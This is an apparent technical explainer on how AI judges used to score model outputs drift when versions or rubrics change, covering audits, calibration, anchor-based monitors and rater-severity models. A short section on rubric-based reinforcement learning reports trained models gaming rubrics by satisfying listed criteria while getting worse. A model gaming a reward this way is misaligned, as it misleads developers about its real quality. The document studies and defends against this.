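An AI judge does not tire, so while its weights, prompt and settings stay the same, it applies the same standard to the last output of the day as to the first, apart from random variation between runs. The standard changes when someone replaces part of the judge. Providers release new versions and withdraw old ones, and developers rewrite prompts and rubrics. Guo notes in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) that Anthropic alone released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026.

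A provider can also replace a team's judge without being asked, because a model's name is often an alias that the provider can point to a different model. To check for this, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score the same 12 essays at three points during a large study. The check revealed a different problem when all 12 test requests to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, failed because the provider had closed access to it partway through the study.

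A replacement affects every later verdict at once. As with raters who share a strain, averaging more verdicts does not remove the shift.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge with one formula:

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of an output x on each criterion, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and b raises or lowers every total by the same amount. The function g converts the total into a score, and a higher total never gets a lower score. A new version may differ in any of these.

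Suppose soundness has a weight of 0.7 and novelty 0.3, and g leaves totals unchanged. A proposal with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty scores 6.8, and one with 5 and 8 scores 5.9. If b falls by 1, the scores become 5.8 and 4.9. This is a change of origin, which a team can correct by calibration, that is, by fitting a rule that converts one version's scores to the other's scale.

If the two weights swap, the scores become 5.2 and 7.1, and the second proposal wins. No conversion rule can correct a change of order, because two proposals with the same old score may need different new ones, so someone has to rescore the items. If g flattens until both proposals score 6, the scores no longer distinguish them. Conversion can't restore the difference, and the team should withhold the new judge.

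The consequences for training differ too. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the system produces several outputs for each prompt, and the update depends on each output's advantage. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, write it as

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where r_i is the score of output i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting a point from every score leaves all the advantages unchanged. A change of order rewards different outputs. If all the scores are equal, the advantages are zero and the system learns nothing from that prompt.

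Shifting every score by the same amount can still do harm if developers compare scores with a fixed pass mark or mix scores from two versions of the judge or rubric in one group. In a mixed group, if two outputs are equally good, the one scored by the more lenient version gets the higher score.

### Three replacements with frozen weights

Zhang and Yang tested whether newer judges are stricter, as many teams expect, using three pairs of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such models, so no provider could change them during the study. The judges scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers' ratings were available. Of these proposals, 48 were anchor items: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The other 300 formed the pool.

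The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD), and a positive shift means the new version is stricter. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both versions rank the proposals in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Rank agreement | Tied pairs | Top 30% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 0.61 | 18% | 37% |
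| Gemma 3 → 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 0.51 | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 0.18 | 86% | 59% |

Qwen became more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool, so Zhang and Yang classify the shift as mainly a change of origin. Gemma looked stricter on the anchors, but its shift on the pool was too small to distinguish from zero.

That average is small because large changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The new Gemma was stricter by 0.80 SD on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and more lenient by 0.43 SD on the third they had rated highest. This is a change of order, and it looks like an improvement, because the new Gemma agreed best of the six judges with the reviewers' soundness ratings, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. The class of a change therefore determines how to treat the old scores,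 but not whether to adopt the new standard.

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, so the mean shift is a poor measure of how it changed. With so many ties, the tie-breaking rule largely determines which proposals reach the top 30%. The old version was already unstable, and 38% of its selection changed when it was run twice. Only the new version's final score became uninformative. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its lists of defects separated flawed anchors from clean ones better than the old version's did. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the collapse did not occur on code-review tasks. A judge that works on one task with one prompt may therefore fail with another task or prompt.

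Zhang and Yang also tested whether the versions differed because the newer ones knew more about the topics. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. But the facts covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers found, so better evidence might still bring the versions closer.

### An audit before the switch

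Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to run before the new judge scores anything important. The team chooses anchor items from the kind of work the judge will do, including known good, known flawed and ordinary ones. The old and new versions of the judge each score every anchor at least twice under the same prompt, so the team can measure how much each version's scores vary on the same item. With 48 anchors, two versions and two repeats, this takes 192 calls. The team then works through three questions in order, and the first one answered yes determines what it does.

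| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the score lost resolution? | More than half of the new scores are identical, or good and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 SD | Do not deploy |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | Calibrate |

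About 24 anchors are enough for a healthy judge if the team picks them by type. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors without regard to type, 62% of the draws could not be used to compare good items with flawed ones. The share of identical scores is a more reliable sign of lost resolution than separation is. Mistral's separation of 0.24 was so close to the limit that resampling the anchors triggered the warning only about half the time.

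The audit was tested blind on two pairs of commercial models, with the thresholds fixed in advance. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the two disagreed on 12.5% of decisions, so the audit recommended calibration. On 220 further proposals, the shift was 0.73 SD and the models disagreed on 33% of decisions, which calibration reduced to 19%. DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its smaller one, and the audit again recommended calibration, but nobody checked that result on more proposals. The shift measured on the anchors was too large for Gemma and too small for GPT, so anchors are better for identifying the kind of change than its size.

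The audit's weak point is its question about order. On the proposals, the two versions in each of the three open-weight pairs and the GPT pair agreed with each other on rank less than either agreed with itself. Even Qwen, the supposed change of origin, had an agreement of 0.61 between versions, against 0.70 and 0.68 within them. Applied literally, the audit would reject the new Mistral at the first question, recommend rescoring for the other three pairs and never reach calibration. The blind tests did not expose this because they used only the thresholds for separation and pass-or-fail disagreement. A team needs to decide how much reordering it can tolerate, since every new version seems to bring some.

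### The same papers under two versions

Commercial judges can shift by much more. In November 2026, Guo had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. The models rated each submission from 1 to 4 on the official form, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance.

Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers, while the newer Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 10%. Verdicts on 95 papers changed from positive to negative, and none changed from negative to positive. Between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the share favoured for acceptance fell by 53 percentage points on 60 papers. Running the same version twice on a smaller set of papers changed at most five verdicts. About 24% of all initial human reviews for the conference favoured acceptance, so Opus 4.6 was far more lenient than human reviewers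 and Opus 5.5 was harsher.

Telling the models the target acceptance rate did not help. When the prompt said that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked for ratings to match, Opus 4.6 still favoured 92% of 24 sampled papers, and Opus 5.5 favoured only 12%.

The models also estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions, and these rankings changed much less between versions than the verdicts did. On 57 papers, the percentiles from the two Opus versions correlated at 0.73, although the shares of verdicts favouring acceptance differed by 44 points. Percentiles from two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94, so the order did change somewhat between versions.

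This suggests setting a separate cutoff for each version. If each Opus version accepts its own top 30%, the two agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when each uses its raw ratings. But the cutoffs did not measurably improve agreement with human reviewers. They would also be a poor measure of progress in training, because 30% of outputs would pass regardless of their overall quality.

### Locating the change by swapping critiques

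A new version of an AI judge may find different faults in a paper or weigh the same faults differently. To separate these two effects, Guo removed scores and recommendations from the reviews and asked each version to rate its own critiques and the other version's without seeing the papers.

Across 79 papers, the share favouring acceptance fell by 51 points between the two Opus versions. Three terms add up to this fall:

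- Replacing an Opus 4.6 critique with an Opus 5.5 critique of the same paper lowered the share by 35 points, averaged over the two scorers.
- Replacing the scorer while keeping the critique raised the share by 14 points, so Opus 5.5 was the more lenient reader of a given critique.
- The remaining 30-point fall comes from how each version's full review compares with its rating of its own critique. Opus 4.6 favoured 65% of papers in its reviews but only 28% when it saw just its critiques, a difference of 37 points. For Opus 5.5 the figures were 14% and 7%, a difference of 7.

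For the Gemini pair, the judge's critiques of 24 papers accounted for 51 points of a 71-point fall.

Harsher wording explains only part of the effect. After a rewrite that removed evaluative language but kept each technical point, the Opus critiques still made a difference of 24 points. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked these weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's, so the longer lists were mostly not made up.

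But the split depends on the set-up. When the scorer could also read the paper, Opus 5.5 became the harsher scorer by 14 points. The critiques had a large effect in both set-ups. A team that trains a system on written feedback as well as scores should therefore compare the feedback too, because calibrating the scores doesn't change it.

### How far calibration goes

Sunkavalli measured what calibration can repair, using 977 Brazilian practice essays with human marks on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study shifted severity by more than chance would explain, some making the marking harsher and others more lenient. The average score fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The other three shifts were +45 (Sonnet 4 to 4.5), −19 (Opus 4.5 to 4.6) and −71 (Llama 3.3 to Llama 4).

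Correlation with human marks would not have revealed shifts of this size, since all 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Rescoring the same essays with both versions is more sensitive because differences between essays cancel out. With 20 essays, this paired check detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, required about 100 essays. If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest in the study, the standard error is about 10.5 points with 20 essays and 4.7 with 100, so a 19-point shift stands out clearly only in the larger sample.

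On average, calibration on 100 human-marked essays removed almost all of the apparent 133-point fall, and a single calibration would usually land within 13 points of the right value. It improved the scores of individual essays much less. Across the judges, the typical error against the human marks fell from 191 points to 160 with a constant correction and 154 with a straight-line conversion. Most of the remaining disagreement was over particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of essays before calibration and 10% after, but its wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%.

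The same limit applied to the open-weight judges. The gap between the old and new versions' scores varied from proposal to proposal, and a straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of that variation. For Gemma, every conversion rule that Zhang and Yang fitted on anchors predicted the new scores worse than leaving the old ones unchanged.

### Editing the rubric

Developers often change a standard by rewriting the rubric and keeping the same model as judge, which works only if the judge follows the new text. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on medical conversations with a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. They reversed the meaning of a criterion without changing the conversation or the answer, so the verdict should have reversed too. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama.

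In nearly all the failures, the judge decided that the answer violated both the criterion and its reverse. Some of these verdicts may be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions seeing a doctor fails both a criterion that requires advice to see one and a criterion that requires advice against it. The figures therefore probably overstate how often the judge ignored the rubric, and they come from a single small model.

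Stronger judges have a related problem in that they can give credit for a criterion an answer doesn't meet. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and removed everything the criterion required, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. A new criterion may therefore do little to change the standard a judge actually applies.

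Edits can also change a judge's standard unintentionally. In Guo's study, deleting one sentence that warned against inflating or deflating scores raised the share of favourable ratings by 8 to 21 points, depending on the model. Sunkavalli found that paraphrasing a rubric largely preserved the judges' ranking by severity in Portuguese (τ = 0.89) but changed it considerably in English (τ = 0.56).

A rubric edit therefore needs the same side-by-side test as a new model, run on stored outputs. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure for spreadsheet tasks. Several AI models attempt a task, and the differences between their attempts expose gaps in the rubric. For example, the rubric is incomplete if one attempt calculates totals with live formulas, another pastes in fixed numbers, and no criterion distinguishes them. After each repair, the judge regrades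 the same stored attempts, so a change in scores cannot come from new outputs. The procedure then freezes the accepted rubric and records its hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal later edits.

AI reviewers audited 19 of the repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 regressions. One of the regressions was a repair that accepted a mistake all three models had made. The same danger has been seen with human graders, whose criteria can adapt to the outputs they are grading.

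### Rubrics revised during training

Some developers now revise rubrics during reinforcement learning because a system may learn to satisfy the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric does not cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its untrained predecessor when strong judges used the rubric, but lost to it when similar judges compared the answers without one. As one response, the training process for the research system DR Tulu keeps adding penalties for new tricks as they appear, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics.

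Revising a rubric using the system's own outputs can pull it towards what the system already does. Fan and Yoon's method guards against this by anchoring revisions to the initial rubric. Between training stages, a model proposes a clearer wording for a criterion, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". The revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers and a separate review confirms that it keeps the original requirement. Across three datasets, the method revised between 30% and 61% of the criteria.

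The full method raised a small model's score on a hard medical benchmark from 8.8 to 13.0. Training the same model on the final rubric from the start reached only 9.0, or 5% of that gain. On a dental-imaging benchmark, it recovered 21% of the gain. Both results were also worse than ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric, which reached 10.6 on the medical benchmark. Each result comes from a single training run, but they suggest that criteria written to catch a system's late mistakes may be of little use to one that still makes early ones. They also mean that a full description of how such a system was trained has to include the sequence of rubric revisions.

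Chen and colleagues revise the rubric only when its scores stop distinguishing between outputs. They also tested a fixed schedule that alternated between training the system and training the rubric writer. Under that schedule, the share of output groups with identical scores was 27–32% up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000. Identical scores can mean that the rubric is too coarse or that the outputs are alike, so their method first measures how varied the outputs are and sends only the varied groups to the rubric writer. With this method, the share of groups with identical scores stayed between 22% and 25% late in training.

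The rubric writer is rewarded for widening the gap between two outputs in the direction the old rubric ranked them, which is an improvement only if that ranking was right. If the old rubric ranked the wrong output higher, the rubric writer learns to produce a new rubric that favors that output by a wider margin. Chen and colleagues train without human labels, which could correct such errors, although their system scored higher on average than the alternatives on eight benchmarks.

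### A checklist for replacing a judge

1. **Pin the version.** Use downloaded weights or a dated version instead of an alias, and store the prompt, rubric and settings with every score. A provider can still withdraw a pinned model, so score a reference set while the old judge is available.
2. **Score old and new side by side.** Give both judges the same anchors and a sample of current outputs, with repeats, before the new judge affects training. Change the model and the rubric in separate steps, or it will be unclear which of them caused a shift.
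3. **Classify the change.** Check first for scores bunched on one value, then for reordering beyond the judges' own inconsistency, then for a shift in the average. Look at weak and strong outputs separately, because opposite shifts can cancel out.
4. **Act on the result.** Withhold a judge that has lost resolution. If the order has changed, keep the old judge or rescore the stored data, depending on which standard the people responsible want. If mainly the origin has moved, calibrate and test the pass mark on a larger sample. Never mix scores from two versions within one training group, and keep the anchors for regular checks after the switch.

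## Telling a changed judge from a changed system

### Quality minus severity

The simplest model of a score is

score = quality − severity

where severity is how low the judge scores the same work compared with a reference. A lower average on new outputs can therefore mean lower quality, higher severity or some of each. Collecting more new outputs doesn't help, because the quality of each one is unknown. Zupanc and Štrumbelj faced the same problem with essay marks. Adding a constant to every essay's quality and to every rater's severity leaves all the predicted marks unchanged.

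Telling a changed judge from a changed system is an identification problem in statistics. Solving it requires items whose quality cannot have changed, so teams use anchor items, which are stored outputs with fixed reference labels. If an anchor's score changes by more than the judge's usual inconsistency, the judge has changed.

Suppose the average score of new outputs falls from 0.70 to 0.62, while the average score of re-scored anchors falls by 0.06. If the judge became stricter by the same amount on everything, that strictness accounts for 0.06 of the fall in new scores, and lower quality accounts for the other 0.02. If the standard errors of the two falls are 0.01 for the new outputs and 0.015 for the anchors, the standard error of the estimated fall in quality is about 0.018. The team could then be confident that the judge changed, but not that the system did.

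The subtraction gives the wrong answer if the judge became stricter only on some outputs. Suppose the judge now takes 0.10 off every answer without sources. If 60% of the anchors lack sources, their average still falls by 0.06. But if only 20% of new outputs lack sources, the stricter judging accounts for only 0.02 of their fall, so quality fell by 0.06 rather than the 0.02 that the subtraction gives. Anchors are therefore better for detecting that a judge has changed than for measuring how much the system has changed.

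### Frozen anchors and a betting process

Li's method for attributing drift runs two monitors side by side. The main one watches the system. A cheap AI judge scores every output, and a stronger judge scores a sample, which corrects the cheap judge's errors. This monitor raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that quality on some rubric and topic has fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level. But if the strong judge changes, the alarm may be false, so a second monitor watches the strong judge:

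1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a fixed set of outputs with human labels. Li's main set-up has 200.
2. After every five new outputs, the strong judge re-scores one anchor drawn at random.
3. The monitor computes the gap g = (y − h + 1)/2, where y is the judge's score and h the human label, both between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.5 means that they agree, and a lower gap means that the judge was harsher.
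4. The monitor compares g with a baseline q, the original judge's average gap over all the anchors. The original judge can therefore disagree with the human labels, as long as the average disagreement stays the same.

The monitor turns these gaps into evidence by placing imaginary bets. Each rubric has two accounts, one that gains when the gap falls below the baseline and one that gains when it rises above it. Every account starts with a wealth of 1. After each anchor, the first kind of account multiplies its wealth by

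1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets λ using earlier gaps only and keeps it small enough that wealth can never become negative.

In the simplest case, every anchor starts with a gap of 0.50, and the judge then becomes 0.10 harsher, which lowers each gap to 0.45. With the largest permitted bet, λ = 2, each anchor multiplies the account's wealth by 1.10. The wealth passes 100 after 49 anchors, which corresponds to 245 new outputs. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so wealth usually grows more slowly.

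If the judge has not changed, the average gap of a randomly drawn anchor is q, so the expected multiplier is 1 and the bets are fair. An account that makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever growing from 1 to 100, by Ville's inequality (1939). Li's first dataset has five rubrics with two accounts each, so an alarm threshold of 100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 10%. In general, the threshold is 2R/α for R rubrics and an accepted false alarm chance of α.

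A team can check the monitor as often as it likes because Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm across all the checks together, including any the team makes because the wealth looks high. An ordinary significance test limits false alarms only for a single check at a time chosen in advance. At the 5% level, 20 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

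The guarantee requires an accurate baseline. Li's experiments replay stored scores, so the unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score. A live judge varies between runs, so a baseline from a single pass will be slightly off. This makes the bets slightly unfair, which can eventually cause a false alarm. Scoring every anchor several times at the start reduces the problem.

### Why the anchors need a head start

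Li's rule combines the two monitors using a guard window of W outputs:

- The verdict is "none" if neither monitor raises an alarm.
- It is "judge" if the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main one or at most W outputs after it.
- It is "system" if the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor does not do so within the window.

A worse system cannot affect the anchors, so the chance of wrongly blaming the judge stays below α. The chance of wrongly blaming the system has no such limit, because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, which can set off the main monitor. If the anchor monitor responds more than W outputs later, the verdict will be "system" even though only the judge changed.

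The anchor monitor therefore has to be fast compared with the main one. Li tested this by lowering the judge's scores by 0.25 partway through 120 simulated streams of outputs, with W = 50. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring per five outputs, the rule never identified the system alone as the cause. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 outputs, it did so in 98 streams, and the anchor monitor's typical delay rose from 120 outputs to 420. Li also says that larger anchor sets produce faster alarms, but each check uses one anchor regardless of set size, so a larger set probably helps mainly by representing the judge's work better.

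Improving the main monitor can make attribution worse. In a test with a stricter scoring prompt and unchanged anchors, the share of judge changes blamed on the system rose from 3% to 33% as the main monitor went from the setting that used the fewest resources to the most sensitive one. A team that puts more effort into watching the system should also re-score anchors more often. It can also widen the guard window, which takes few extra resources but makes the team wait longer before it can blame the system.

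### What the monitor caught and missed

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, one for AI assistants' answers and one for summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, and the change came after the first 300.

One test replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, as a provider might do without notice. Average scores rose by at most 0.07 on any rubric. The verdict was "judge" in all 60 runs on the assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, and the other ten runs ended in "none". The median delay was about 500 outputs. The rule never attributed the change to the system, but this is weak evidence that it attributes changes correctly, because the main monitor responds only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

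The harder test kept the same model but told it to reserve top marks for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on the answers and 0.23 on the summaries, enough to set off the main monitor. With W = 300, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs on the answers, compared with 91 when W was 50. On the summaries it was "judge" every time. Li's abstract gives this last result as 240 out of 240, but the detailed results cover 120 runs.

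In half of these runs the system had become worse too. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict, because an alarm from a changed judge is not good evidence about the system. This is reasonable, but a real fault can go unreported until the team has dealt with the judge and checked the system again. A verdict of "none" doesn't prove that the system hasn't become worse, either. When only the system became worse, the method detected the change in 41 of 60 runs on the answers and 56 of 60 on the summaries.

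Li also gave the same anchor scores to two older kinds of detector. The rolling z-test compares the average gap in a recent window with the baseline and repeats the test after every anchor at the 5% level. Page–Hinkley, which dates from 1954, adds up deviations from the average and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. Li set its threshold using 60 streams in which nothing changed. The results for the assistants' answers were:

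| Detector | False alarms when nothing changed | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected | Median delay, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting process | 3% | 97% | 97% | 370 outputs |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 138 outputs |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% | 530 outputs |

This comparison does not count alarms raised before the change as detections, which is apparently why the betting process scores 97% here but 60 out of 60 above. The z-test is much faster, but a team would learn little from its alarms. Page–Hinkley keeps false alarms low but misses nearly all of the small shifts from the version change. It does better on the summaries, where it catches the version change 40% of the time, compared with 83% for the betting process.

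The arrangement costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. At Li's prices, that is about $1.00 per 1,000 outputs instead of $1.56, and about 31 cents of the $1.00 goes to the anchors. A version costing 21% as much missed most faults in the system. These figures leave out the human labels, which may be the largest expense.

A delay of 500 outputs may be acceptable on a dashboard, but online training can move a system some way towards the new standard in that time. Re-scoring all 200 anchors costs about 31 cents, so a team that trains its system every few hours could do this before each update. When a judge is due to be replaced, scoring the same items with both the old and new judges is faster still. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect most of the version changes.

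### Modelling the severity of human raters

Exam researchers usually separate quality from severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates both from the same table of scores. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, uses a version in which each rater's severity can change over time:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = 1.7(θ − β_t − d_k)

Here P_k is the probability that the rater gives an essay a score of k, and θ is the quality of the essay, taken as a measure of the student's ability. β_t is the rater's severity at time t, and d_k is the difficulty of moving from a score of k − 1 to k. The factor 1.7 only sets the scale. If a rater is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4 and then becomes stricter by 0.5, the odds of a 4 against a 3 fall from 1 to about 0.43.

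The formula contains only the difference between quality and severity, so the identification problem remains. Suppose Ana marks one pile of essays and Ben marks another. If Ben's marks are lower, his pile may be weaker or he may be stricter. Exam boards solve this by giving raters some of the same essays. If Ana and Ben both mark some essays, and Ben and Carla both mark others, the model can compare all three raters even though Ana and Carla share no essays.

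To detect drift, a team also needs ratings of the same items at different times. If all raters mark the same essays on Monday and a new set on Tuesday, lower marks on Tuesday could mean weaker essays or stricter raters. Uto instead gave each rater the essays in a different random order, so raters usually marked the same essay on different days. Even if all the raters had become stricter together, an essay's later marks would have tended to be lower than its earlier ones. A labelling team can do the same by spreading repeat ratings over several days or weeks.

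Raters who work in both periods can also link the two. O'Neill (1999), in *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time*, describes a case in which four raters provide the link, and two of them shift relative to the other two. The first pair may have become more lenient or the second pair stricter, and the scores fit both explanations equally well. O'Neill recommends using more linking raters and choosing those whose severity has been stable in the past. For AI outputs, a downloaded model with fixed weights and settings could serve as a linking rater, because its severity on a given item does not change. It would need to be checked against human labels, since it can be consistently wrong.

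Uto tested the model on raters who drifted on purpose. Ten ordinary raters marked 134 student essays over four days, using a five-point scale. Five other raters marked the same essays under special instructions, and three of these were told to change their severity from day to day. The model estimated their severity as follows, with higher numbers meaning stricter:

| Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
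|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become stricter | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Become more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Alternate | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 |

The estimates match the instructions closely, except that the third rater was supposed to be stricter on day 4 than on day 2 and was about equally strict on both. But this was an easy test, because the drift was large and 15 people marked every essay. The instructions gave only the direction of the drift, so the experiment cannot show whether the model measured its size correctly. The model's overall index of drift was slightly higher for one of the ordinary raters (0.37) than for the rater told to become more lenient (0.33). A high index is therefore a reason to check a rater's work, but it does not by itself show that anything is wrong.

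Uto's main innovation is to assume that a rater's severity today is probably close to yesterday's. This helps when data are scarce. In simulations with two raters per essay, it reduced the typical error in estimated severity from 0.40 to 0.28. The assumption suits people whose standards shift gradually better than it suits an AI judge that a provider replaces overnight. When Uto configured the model for very little drift and gave it few ratings per essay, it underestimated the changes in severity.

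### Scoring old work again

A more direct method is to have current raters score old work again. Exams often repeat some questions from year to year so that results stay comparable. This works for multiple-choice questions, but if students do worse on a repeated essay question, they may be weaker or the raters may be stricter. Tate (1999), in *A cautionary note on IRT-based linking of tests with polytomous items*, argued that linking tests through repeated questions needs modification when raters score the answers and their severity may vary. Yen, Ochieng and colleagues, in *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, re-scored the first year's test and adjusted statewide results for the change in raters.

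For AI systems, this means that the team has to store the system's answers as well as a fixed set of prompts. The answers to the same prompts may change with every update, so if the team stores only the prompts, lower scores could still come from either the system or the judge.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests school students across the United States, routinely gives current raters answers that earlier raters scored. NAEP's *t statistics*, part of its technical documentation, explains how supervisors check for a shift in scoring. They divide the average difference between old and new scores by its standard error. If the result is below −1.5 or above 1.5, the raters stop until the trainer and supervisor have a plan to correct the problem, usually by discussing examples or retraining.

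When many answers are compared, this limit raises a false alarm about 15% of the time, and repeated checks will raise more false alarms. That may be acceptable when a false alarm leads only to a discussion among raters, but the limit would be a poor rule for deciding whether to withdraw a new version of an AI system.

The choice of which old answers to rescore can make raters seem to have drifted when they haven't. Suppose 80% of answers deserve a pass, and raters make the wrong decision on 10% of answers, both last year and this year. A team has raters rescore 50 answers that passed last year and 50 that failed. About 61 will pass this time, which makes the raters look more lenient although nothing has changed. Because good answers are common, about 31% of last year's fails were good answers failed by mistake, and most of these now pass. A sample of 100 with last year's actual proportions,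 74 passes and 26 fails, would produce about 74 passes again.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, studied this problem in a large simulation. Standard paired tests raised far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of answers at each original score, but worked well when the sample matched the original distribution. For other samples, they propose taking all answers that first received a given score, such as 2, and comparing the new scores with second scores that other raters gave at the time. These tests had average false-alarm rates of 1% to 2% and still detected most real shifts.

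Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another. A team that picks anchors by the old judge's scores, for example half high and half low, should therefore run the old judge on them again and use the second set of scores as the baseline. Otherwise the old judge's random errors will look like a change when the new judge does not repeat them.

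### Where anchors fail

Anchors may not represent the outputs that the judge now scores. The new version of Gemma, for example, looked stricter on the anchors than on the wider pool. Online training makes the mismatch worse, because the system learns to produce outputs unlike those in the anchor set. Regularly adding recent outputs to the set helps, if the team labels them and gives them their own baseline.

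Li's monitor tracks only the average gap, so it can also miss opposite changes on weak and strong outputs that cancel out. Even when the average moves, it may show only a small part of the change. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated verbosity only 0.07 higher on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of just 0.46. Running the monitor separately on anchors with high and low human labels would catch some of these changes.

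Drift confined to one topic is hard to detect for a similar reason. If a judge becomes 0.20 stricter on programming answers and these are a tenth of the anchors, the average falls by only 0.02. Li pools the anchors across topics because there are too few to divide, and acknowledges that this makes local drift harder to find. Li's results for the main monitor suggest that pooling can seriously weaken detection. A pooled version never detected a mild fault confined to one topic. A version that tracked each topic separately detected it about half the time when the strong judge scored 20% of outputs, and nearly three-quarters of the time when it scored 30%.

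Using separate anchor accounts for each topic would slow the detection of some changes. With six equally common topics, the alarm threshold would rise from 100 to 600, and each topic would get a sixth of the re-scorings. For small shifts, evidence grows roughly with the square of the shift. On that basis, separate accounts would detect a change in one topic about four times as fast as pooled ones, but could take up to eight times as long to detect a change that affects every topic equally. A team that expects both kinds of change could run both sets of accounts and divide the permitted false-alarm rate between them.

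The judge may also have learned the anchors. If they come from a public dataset that a new AI judge was trained on, the judge could reproduce the human labels while applying a different standard to everything else, and its scores on the anchors would look stable. The same can happen if developers tune the judge's prompt to do well on the anchors, or if human raters recognise the check items. Anchors should therefore be private and mixed in with ordinary work, and the team should not use them to improve the judge.

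Finally, human labels can go out of date. If a company decides that medical answers must mention uncertainty, a judge applying the new rule will move away from the old labels. The monitor will then detect a real change in the judge, but the new judgments will be correct. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically to set a new baseline. The team should also keep the old labels as a record of how far its standard has moved.

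Fresh labels avoid this problem but have others. The weekly check in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* oversamples newer catalogue items, where the team expects the most drift. Several people label each output, and the team compares both the judge and each rater with the majority. This partly allows for harder outputs, since those should also lower agreement among the raters. But if all the raters have changed their standards together, a judge that has stayed the same will appear to have drifted.

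Frozen anchors and fresh labels are more informative together. If the judge's scores on the anchors are stable but its agreement with people on new outputs falls, the judge may be bad at scoring that kind of output, or people's standards may have changed. To find out which, the team can ask its current raters to relabel some of the old anchors without seeing the original labels.

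## Deciding whether to follow a changed standard

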